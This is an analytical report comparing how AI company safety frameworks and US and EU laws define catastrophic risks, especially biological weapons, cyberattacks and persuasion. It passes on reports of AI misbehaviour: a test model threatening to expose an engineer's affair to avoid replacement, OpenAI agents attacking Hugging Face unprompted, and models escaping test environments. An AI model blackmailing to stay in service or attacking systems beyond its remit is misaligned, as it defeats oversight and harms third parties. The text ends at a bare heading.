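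In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", taking its safeguards into account. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low "but with substantial uncertainty", and judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce such weapons.

A low estimate is consistent with strong safeguards, partly because the safeguards are one reason the estimate is low. Their presence is not evidence that the danger is high. OpenAI follows a similar rule. It writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

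### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a set of rules for preventing "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests most closely for risks in its "Tracked Categories", which in the April 2025 version are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A risk must meet all five criteria below to qualify. OpenAI didn't say which of them persuasion fails, so the last two columns compare the criteria with the evidence on biology and persuasion.

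| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | A novice makes a known pathogen with AI's help | People act on AI propaganda, but the path to mass deaths is long |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Good tests of knowledge, weakly linked to laboratory success | Good tests of stated views, weakly linked to behaviour |
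| Severe | Harm above OpenAI's minimum | Met by a contagious pathogen | Disputed |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost, or for that attacker, with tools from about 2021 | Depends on uplift, which is uncertain | AI is about as persuasive as ordinary campaigning, and somewhat cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot remedy | An outbreak could be very hard to stop | Opinions can change back, but election results stand for years |

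Persuasion meets the severity criterion less well than biology does, but biology doesn't clearly meet every criterion. If Ho and Berg are right about the existing biology tests, those tests probably don't "closely track" the potential for severe harm. OpenAI accepted imperfect measurement for biology, so difficulty of measurement alone can't explain why it removed persuasion.

OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards for recording where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and continuing to investigate influence operations.

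The framework also has a second tier, "Research Categories", for risks that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It left persuasion out of this tier too. By the framework's definitions, OpenAI therefore treated persuasion as unlikely even to contribute to severe harm. That is a stronger claim than saying that nobody can measure persuasion well, and OpenAI published no evidence for it with the framework.

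In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of AI models. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. This is in effect an objection to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since damage to individuals can be serious without killing thousands of people. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as AI systems came closer to posing them.

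An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision. He told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous risk than help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. It is ambiguous because the same skill can help people. In one line of research, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But the large experiments published later in 2025 showed that researchers can measure at least part of the risk before a public release by recruiting volunteers.

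### Whether severity justifies the difference

The main defence of treating biology and persuasion differently is that a biological attack could be far worse. Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attacks as "low-probability/high-impact" and says it focuses on them because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and because cheaper DNA and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to obtain. Recorded misuse was evidently not the deciding factor, since Anthropic's ASL-3 filters don't cover cyberattacks, which have by far the most recorded incidents.

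A simple cost-benefit rule shows how severity changes the amount of evidence needed. A safeguard is worth having if

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the amount by which it reduces the probability of the harm, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million and a biological attack would cause $200 billion of damage. The safeguard is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of an attack by more than 0.05 percentage points. If a manipulation campaign would cause $1 billion of damage, the reduction has to be more than 10 percentage points.

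By this reasoning, a company can demand much stronger evidence about persuasion than about biology without being inconsistent. A biology filter can also be narrower, because few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. A filter against political persuasion would have to distinguish propaganda from speeches, campaign leaflets and school essays, and would probably block a lot of legitimate writing.

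The defence is weakest on L, because we don't know how much damage a manipulated election would do. The figure of $1 billion could be far too low if the manipulation put a reckless government in power. We also partly assume the severity of a biological attack, since the known attacks have killed few people. But natural pandemics at least show that a contagious virus can kill millions, and we have no comparable evidence of how bad AI persuasion could get.

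One reason to act early on biology is that nobody can recall a virus once it has spread, whereas Anthropic can switch off a filter that turns out to be unnecessary. The argument is less clear for persuasion. In the American election experiment, most of the effect on candidate preference seemed to fade within about a month, but the result of an election held in the meantime would still stand. People who have changed their minds may also see nothing to correct, which makes harmful persuasion harder to undo than a mistake they recognise.

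Differences in severity and irreversibility can therefore justify weaker safeguards for persuasion. They are a poor reason to stop testing, because a company would need tests to find out whether its low estimate of the harm was still right.

### The return of manipulation

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the equivalent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. The threshold concerns models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company kept manipulation alongside CBRN and cyber when it revised the framework in April 2026, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

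Google DeepMind (2026) described its method in March. Researchers recruit people, record their views and randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group has no AI, and the other two talk to models that the researchers steer, more explicitly in one group than in the other. The researchers then measure changes in attitudes and behaviour, and explain the experiment to participants. They assess how effective a model is at manipulation and its propensity to manipulate. Measuring behaviour improves on testing attitudes alone, because attitudes and behaviour matched poorly in the petition experiments.

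Google DeepMind calls the threshold "exploratory", and a word such as "substantially" leaves a lot of room for judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the company's paper on its approach, describes standards in this area as "still nascent". Even so, the tests show that a company can assess manipulation before releasing a model, which the anonymous researcher had thought difficult.

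OpenAI brought manipulation back in 2026 because EU rules cover harmful manipulation. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists manipulation beside cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control over AI. The company still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own priorities.

The new framework treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. For each of those, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and sets three tiers of model capability. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. That can't fully explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI set tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory too.

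OpenAI's cautious rule for uncertain cases lets it treat a model as having reached a biological tier if it can't rule this out. The rule can't apply to manipulation, which has no tiers. The burden of proof for manipulation is therefore much the same as in April 2025, even though manipulation is officially on the list.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be a better response to manipulation than testing before release. This is sensible for influence operations, because much of the danger depends on fake accounts, stolen identities and access to an audience, which no test of a model would reveal. Monitoring is less useful for detecting a general increase in a model's persuasiveness, because an ordinary conversation in which a chatbot changes somebody's vote may look the same in the company's records as one in which it doesn't. OpenAI could both test and monitor, as it does for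 biology.

### How much evidence policy should require

Researchers who advise governments have had a similar debate about laws. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell criticise politicians and researchers who oppose major AI rules until there is stronger evidence of harm. Their examples include members of Congress who objected to a California bill in 2024 because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They also cite an article in which Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

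Casper and colleagues reply that demanding evidence can prevent people from collecting it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but is a reason to introduce reporting and testing rules sooner. They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by independent experts, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers.

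They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. Such delay is a real danger, but the comparison doesn't show that any particular call for evidence is insincere or wrong. A more specific criticism is that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect.

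The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. In a second article, published in July 2025, Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors also warned that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty, and wrote that governments should not stay idle while evidence is limited. The article disclosed several authors' company roles. It recommended incentives for testing models before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for independent researchers. All of these would help produce evidence, as Casper and colleagues had wanted.

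They still differ in emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools. That is the right quantity to measure, but in biology a reliable estimate could take a long time, which would delay any rule that depends on one. Bommasani and colleagues also propose that governments and companies agree in advance which findings would trigger which response, which would help with this problem. Anthropic's thresholds are an example, but the company still had to use judgement with Opus 4, even though the model's result fell on the acceptable side of the line.

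*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, lead efforts to reach scientific consensus on the evidence. Conference participants have the technical knowledge, but Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference. A consensus reached there would need safeguards against companies judging evidence about their own products.

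Anthropic's filters are a rule of substance because they limit what users can get from a model, so it is fair to ask for evidence that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its safety rules concerns process because it ended a testing requirement, and both sides in the policy dispute favour testing before release. Such tests need not be expensive. Paying 2,000 volunteers $5 each would cost $10,000, whereas the laboratory trial in biology cost $1.9 million.

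Companies may also avoid the tests for legal reasons. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers they find, because the documents could help an opponent in court. A company that measures how well its model manipulates people creates such a document, which gives competitors that never run the test an advantage that a legal duty to test would remove.

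## California's definition of catastrophic risk and later US proposals

On 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires some AI testing and reporting by law. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can choose their own tests and thresholds. But the framework and assessments only have to cover "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which dangers a company must consider.

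### The definition

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

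- It provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's for "severe harm".

The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion applies a counterfactual test, since a model that repeats a published textbook adds little to what its user could already do. But the law doesn't define "substantially similar". If a model combined facts from 50 public papers into one workable plan, lawyers could argue about whether that plan was already public.

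### Three examples

The table applies the definition to Anthropic's GTG-1002 espionage case and to two hypothetical cases.

| Element | Espionage campaign of 2025 | AI help with a biological weapon | Chatbot campaign that shifts an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conduct | A cyberattack, but people approved the main steps | Yes, if the help is at an expert's level | None |
| Scale of harm | No known deaths, and no known loss near $1 billion | Could exceed 50 deaths | A changed result is neither an injury nor a property loss |
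| Single incident | Unclear, with about 30 targets | Yes, for one release | Unclear |
| Public-information exclusion | Covers information, not a model's actions | Covers help that is available elsewhere | Not needed |
| Outcome | Not a catastrophe under the law | Can be a catastrophic risk before anyone tries it | Outside the definition |

In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and decided when to break in, so the model was probably under meaningful human oversight. But the law doesn't define "meaningful", and California's attorney general could argue that a few minutes of human approval for several hours of the model's work is not enough. Even then, the harm would fall far below the law's threshold. The law's definition of property includes intangible property, which might cover stolen data, but it is hard to value data that the owner still has.

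The definition concerns future risk, though, and a small attack can be evidence that a large one is foreseeable. The system that Google found in 2026 attacked websites without human involvement, so it would meet the test for conduct. Damage above $1 billion is also realistic, since the NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017 without modern AI.

The single-incident requirement fits the recorded attacks less well. Britain's cyber agency found that AI agents mainly let attackers do familiar things faster and more often. If agents broke into 1,000 companies and each lost $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come near the threshold. An AI developer could reasonably treat these as separate incidents unless the same flaw or operation connected them.

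The law's biological example does not require a past attack, because a foreseeable and material risk is enough. Benchmarks are directly relevant to whether a model's help is "expert-level", but they are less informative about whether that help would materially contribute to deaths, which depends on what the user could do in a laboratory. The law sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, which is a lower bar than finding a material risk. Another company could conclude from the laboratory trial, in which novices gained no clear benefit, that models of that generation posed no catastrophic risk.

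The duty to report incidents is much narrower than the duty to assess risks. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a biological case generally qualifies only if harm has occurred. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, described the duty more broadly. His office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* lists "model-enabled CBRN threats" among the events that companies would have to report. Under the law's wording, Anthropic would not have to report its five cases of suspicious research, because nobody has shown that they caused any harm. The law therefore generally doesn't require companies to report early signs of a biological attack, which would be some of the most useful evidence.

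The election example is excluded at the first step, regardless of how many votes the chatbot changes. Arguing for a candidate is not a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes, and a chatbot that does what its operator wants has not evaded anyone's control.

The law can cover deceiving people for money, because it includes theft "by false pretense". The dating apps in Anthropic's September 2026 report might meet the law's conduct test if nobody meaningfully supervised their invented characters. But those characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and if nobody else was involved, each person would have to lose more than $40,000 on average for total losses to pass $1 billion. A court would also have to treat thousands of separate deceptions as one incident.

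### What lawmakers cited

SB 53 followed a broader bill by Wiener, SB 1047, which would have required safety measures and outside audits. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. He agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of experts for a report, which they published in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group.

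The experts wrote, in a passage Wiener's office later quoted, that more evidence had emerged, even since their March draft, that AI models contribute to CBRN risks from novices and to loss of control. They cited AI companies' own reports of "concerning capability jumps". In the three months after the draft, Anthropic had published its results for Opus 4, including its small planning trial with novices.

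The experts' claim was reasonable in June 2025, but evidence of a risk can grow without showing that the risk is large, and this evidence came mostly from tests of capability and planning. The laboratory trial published eight months later gave less support to the part of the claim about novices. The quoted passage also doesn't mention cyberattacks or persuasion specifically, so it doesn't explain why the law includes cyberattacks and leaves out persuasion.

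The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the evidence more fully in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. On biology, the committee cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within an hour, students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained advice on making and spreading them. The exercise had no comparison group without chatbots, and nobody tested the advice in a laboratory. On chemistry, the committee cited a 2022 study in which a modified drug-design system produced computer designs for 40,000 potential warfare agents in six hours. That system was a specialised tool rather than the kind of model SB 53 covers.

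In its brief account of cyberattacks, the committee described models that could find and exploit flaws by themselves, but it cited no specific attack. Anthropic did not publish its account of GTG-1002 until November, so the law's cyber clause came before the recorded cases that now make cyber the best-documented of the three risks.

The committee did discuss persuasion in some detail. It cited attempts to influence elections with deepfakes, studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, and the secret Reddit experiment. It warned that such methods, used at scale, "could undermine democratic institutions". However, the analysis is unreliable where it states that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, because the article it cites is about automated bots in general.

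Even so, the evidence on persuasion included a randomised trial and a field experiment. The evidence on loss of control came mainly from laboratory tests, such as one in which a model threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed about that risk and that evidence for it was limited, though growing. The law nevertheless lists loss of control and omits political persuasion. Lawmakers had evidence that AI could persuade people, so they didn't omit persuasion out of ignorance.

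The committee justified the list by asking, as the experts' report had, whether AI adds risk beyond that from older technology, such as search engines. It argued that each listed item had required expert knowledge before advanced AI. This describes biological weapons and complex cyberattacks well, but not assault and theft. Political persuasion partly fails the test of added risk, since AI seems to be about as persuasive as conventional campaigning. But biology didn't clearly pass it either, because nobody had yet shown that AI helps novices in a laboratory.

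### Severity, free speech and politics

The record shows what lawmakers heard and enacted, but not why they left persuasion out. At least three explanations are plausible.

Severity is the simplest explanation for why the law leaves out persuasion. The law covers mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, and a manipulated election usually causes neither. If lawmakers had only added persuasion to the list of conduct, the clause would seldom have applied. They would also have needed a different measure of harm, such as the number of votes changed, which nobody can yet estimate well.

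Free-speech law is another possible reason. The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, including a campaign's use of a chatbot to argue for its candidate. Even false statements have some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. Governments can still punish fraud, which involves lying to obtain money or property. SB 53 similarly covers theft by deception but not political persuasion.

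Two court rulings had also shown Californian lawmakers that such rules could be legally risky. In September 2024, a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment because it made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as disinformation. A month later, a federal judge blocked most of another California law restricting deceptive AI-generated election material.

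A duty to test for persuasion might survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a limit on what a chatbot may argue. A company can measure how much its model changes people's opinions without deciding which opinions are acceptable. But if the company had to publish its view of what counts as manipulation, the duty would be more like the reporting rule that the appeals court rejected. Free-speech law is a good reason for caution but not a complete explanation, and the committee's analysis contains no free-speech argument.

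Politics may have mattered too. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had already vetoed one of his bills, and a dispute about political speech would probably have made it harder to get. Late amendments also narrowed SB 53 by removing independent audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. However, in a letter the committee printed, three trade groups objected to matters such as trade secrets, whistleblower rules and fines, not to the list of risks.

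Wiener's office also presented the law as a way to make companies' voluntary commitments binding. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its rules in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation only in September, the month Newsom signed the bill. A law modelled on company practice is likely to have the same gaps. This explanation for the law's omission of persuasion is an inference from the dates and the similarity of the lists, and the lawmakers do not give it in any of their documents.

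SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it is what Casper and colleagues call process regulation. Incomplete evidence is therefore a weaker objection to it than to a ban. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough, though it calls the law a first step.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and companies covered. That mandate doesn't include the list of catastrophic risks. If better evidence of harm from persuasion appears, the legislature will have to reconsider the list on its own initiative.

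### New York's law and the first federal bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished work on SB 53. That version would have required transparency and barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

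The Californian committee found that California's bill and New York's RAISE Act defined their risks similarly. RAISE covers biological weapons and cyberattacks by unsupervised models, but not political persuasion. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Governor Hochul signed it before the attacks of 2026, so those attacks cannot have influenced its original list of risks.

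In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft, unlike the two state laws, did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. Under the draft, the 1,000 break-ins that cost $2 million each could have counted together.

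Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act and restored the single-incident requirement. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), otherwise follows California's definition closely, but it covers help with a "cyber weapon" as well as with CBRN weapons, and it replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available".

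Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that helped a human hacker build a cyber weapon could also qualify, though the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". Human supervision would therefore no longer exclude the 2025 espionage campaign from the list of conduct, but the campaign still wouldn't meet the harm requirement.

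The other change makes uplift more central. Advice from a model would not count if anyone could find it in a library, however good it was, but even mediocre advice might count if it was available nowhere else. This brings the definition closer to what the uplift trials study, although a trial measures what people achieve with help, while the bill's test is only whether the help is public.

The July bill would also have required companies to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. That would have made a clear difference for the July attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 requires companies to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI's duty to report the attack would depend mainly on whether the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

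The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for an initial 45 days if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition leaves out political persuasion, so the secretary could not suspend a model merely for manipulating voters.

### Whether sponsors cited the attacks

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington's attitude after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its cyber abilities in April. He attributes the shift to a test of capability rather than to an attack. The dates support this, since Obernolte and Trahan published their draft the month before the attack on Hugging Face.

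In his statement about the FRONTIER Act in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte mentions catastrophic risk and serious safety incidents but no particular attack. Caleb Knapp of the group Secure AI Now, who supports the bill, does name one. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, he cites the Hugging Face case as an example of AI misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

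Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors of a separate bill from the same day cited the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm.

By early December 2026 Congress had three broader proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The July version of Trahan's bill would have overridden SB 53 and RAISE, but none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws.

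The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills by the powers they would create, not by the harms they list, so their comparison doesn't show whether any of the bills covers persuasion. The sponsors' statements better explain what prompted the bills.

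In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models escape test environments and "hack other companies' systems", a direct reference to the kind of cyber incident seen in July. Beyer mentioned "recent AI incidents" without naming any. None of the three mentioned biological weapons or political persuasion in the announcement.

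Schiff (2026) had made a similar argument in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, warning of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He also listed foreign interference online among Congress's past failures, but as a lesson from social media rather than an example of what AI had done.

The incidents that most clearly influenced these sponsors were therefore cyberattacks, but they were unusual because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In most of the recorded cases, criminals and spies deliberately used AI. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits the July attack particularly well, because it would make developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A hacker who directs a model to break into a company intends the result, so the rule might not apply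 to the hacker or to the model's developer.

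## The EU code of practice and its four required risks

Under the European Union's code of practice, AI companies must assess the risk of harmful manipulation from their most advanced models, while California's law does not cover political persuasion. The code explains how to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

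The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code, with advice from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the part that concerns misuse.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the main incentive to sign is that regulators will presume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. However, the safety and security chapter warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google,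 Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any part of the code.

### A test based on foreseeable harm

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

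Because of the word "or", the EU test doesn't require a past incident, so a company can't dismiss the biological risk just because nobody has confirmed an AI-assisted attack. Unlike California's law, the test sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. A manipulated election could count as harm to fundamental rights or to society.

A risk needs some evidence to count as "reasonably foreseeable", but that evidence need not be complete. The chapter applies the precautionary principle to risks where the data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", and says companies should consider where model development is heading. Rising benchmark scores in biology are therefore relevant even though no trial has shown a clear benefit to novices in the laboratory.

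It is harder to show that a risk is specific to the most advanced models. In the large British persuasion experiments, a model's size mattered less than its post-training and instructions, so a smaller model might be nearly as persuasive. Britain's cyber agency attributed much of the autumn's rise in attacks to free attack tools and cheap open models. A company could therefore have argued that neither risk was specific to its best model. The chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess, which largely rules out that argument.

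| Risk | Key words of the definition | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or increasing the impact they can achieve | Uplift to attackers |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | How the model itself behaves |
| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems" | Uplift to attackers, including in the number of attacks |
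| Harmful manipulation | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Effects on the people a model influences |

The cyber definition mentions "attack scaling", which describes the attacks of autumn 2026 better than the word "sophisticated" does.

The definition of manipulation gives special weight to multi-turn conversations, like those in the election experiments, and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. The chatbots in those experiments were most persuasive when they used factual claims, some of them false. Because the chapter doesn't define "distortion", each company has to decide whether changing somebody's mind with accurate information counts as distortion. The main experiments also recruited ordinary adults, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could manipulate a minister or a judge.

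### How the drafters arrived at the list

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks, which were the four that remain plus large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Most of the list follows recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory passage that mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, discrimination, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. In the final version of the chapter, discrimination is only an example for companies to consider when they look for further risks, and automated research is a possible source of risk.

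The drafters also rewrote the entry on manipulation. The first draft called it "persuasion and manipulation" and, according to Mondaq, described a risk from large-scale disinformation or misinformation, loss of trust in the media and oversimplified knowledge. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the draft gave election interference as an example. The final version defines the risk as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, and leaves out trust in the media.

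That made the risk easier to test. An experiment can show whether a conversation with a model changes beliefs or behaviour, but a decline in trust is hard to trace to one model. The drafters may also have had other reasons for the change.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the code said little publicly about why they chose these four risks. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they promised to take account of international approaches and to be stricter about "uncertain risks of severe harm". The final list also refers to international approaches. In their statement on the finished text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs discuss regular updates, staffing and the number of companies covered, but not the choice of risks.

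New evidence about persuasion probably wasn't the reason the code included manipulation. Disinformation was on the list from the start, and the large election experiments came out five months after the code. The Commission didn't emphasise manipulation at the launch. A press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gave chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk.

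### What evidence companies must produce

For each risk, a signatory must gather outside information such as incident records, evaluate the model, describe how harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. It must also monitor the model after release. Samwald and colleagues list uplift studies, benchmarks and adversarial testing as possible methods of evaluation, so a signatory doesn't have to run an uplift study.

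The evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity. For internal validity, the chapter mentions adequate sample sizes, statistical power and control of confounding factors. A company may show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world. This is a modest demand because the company doesn't have to reduce those differences.

In biology, the standard for statistical power would be hard to meet even with the best evidence, since Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but a laboratory trial takes far longer. Companies may reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but a trial can be out of date before it is published. In practice, companies will probably rely on benchmarks and planning exercises.

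Cyber evaluations can be much more realistic, because testers can have a model attack a closed network. The chapter also requires testers to elicit as much capability from a model as likely attackers would. This addresses a weakness that the GTG-1002 campaign exposed, when the attackers' own software kept Claude working for much longer stretches than the UK's standard test suggested it could.

Persuasion has the opposite problem to biology. A company can easily recruit enough volunteers, but the results are weak evidence about real elections. The code's definition covers behaviour as well as beliefs, so measuring only attitudes would leave behaviour untested.

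Companies can give their estimates of probability and severity in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". This lets them assess a risk for which nobody has good numbers, but outsiders can't check a word against later events as they could check a numerical probability.

The code doesn't set limits on risk. The second draft included performance indicators, some numerical, but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them. Each company therefore decides how much risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, however, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, which OpenAI has not done for manipulation. The code allows other criteria only for risks outside the list, so OpenAI's approach doesn't appear to comply. A regulator that wanted better evidence on persuasion could start with the missing tiers.

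Signatories must also have independent experts test a model, unless it is as safe as one they have already assessed or one released before the code. They can show that a model is as safe partly with quick benchmarks, which are plentiful for biology and cyberattacks but scarce for persuasion.

The chapter's suggested methods for monitoring models after release include watching malware collections, public forums and social media. These should catch attack tools and propaganda that spreads in public, but not private conversations in which a chatbot changes somebody's mind. Companies must also give some outside researchers free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules could help persuasion research most, because far more universities can run survey experiments than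 virology trials.

### Reporting deadlines

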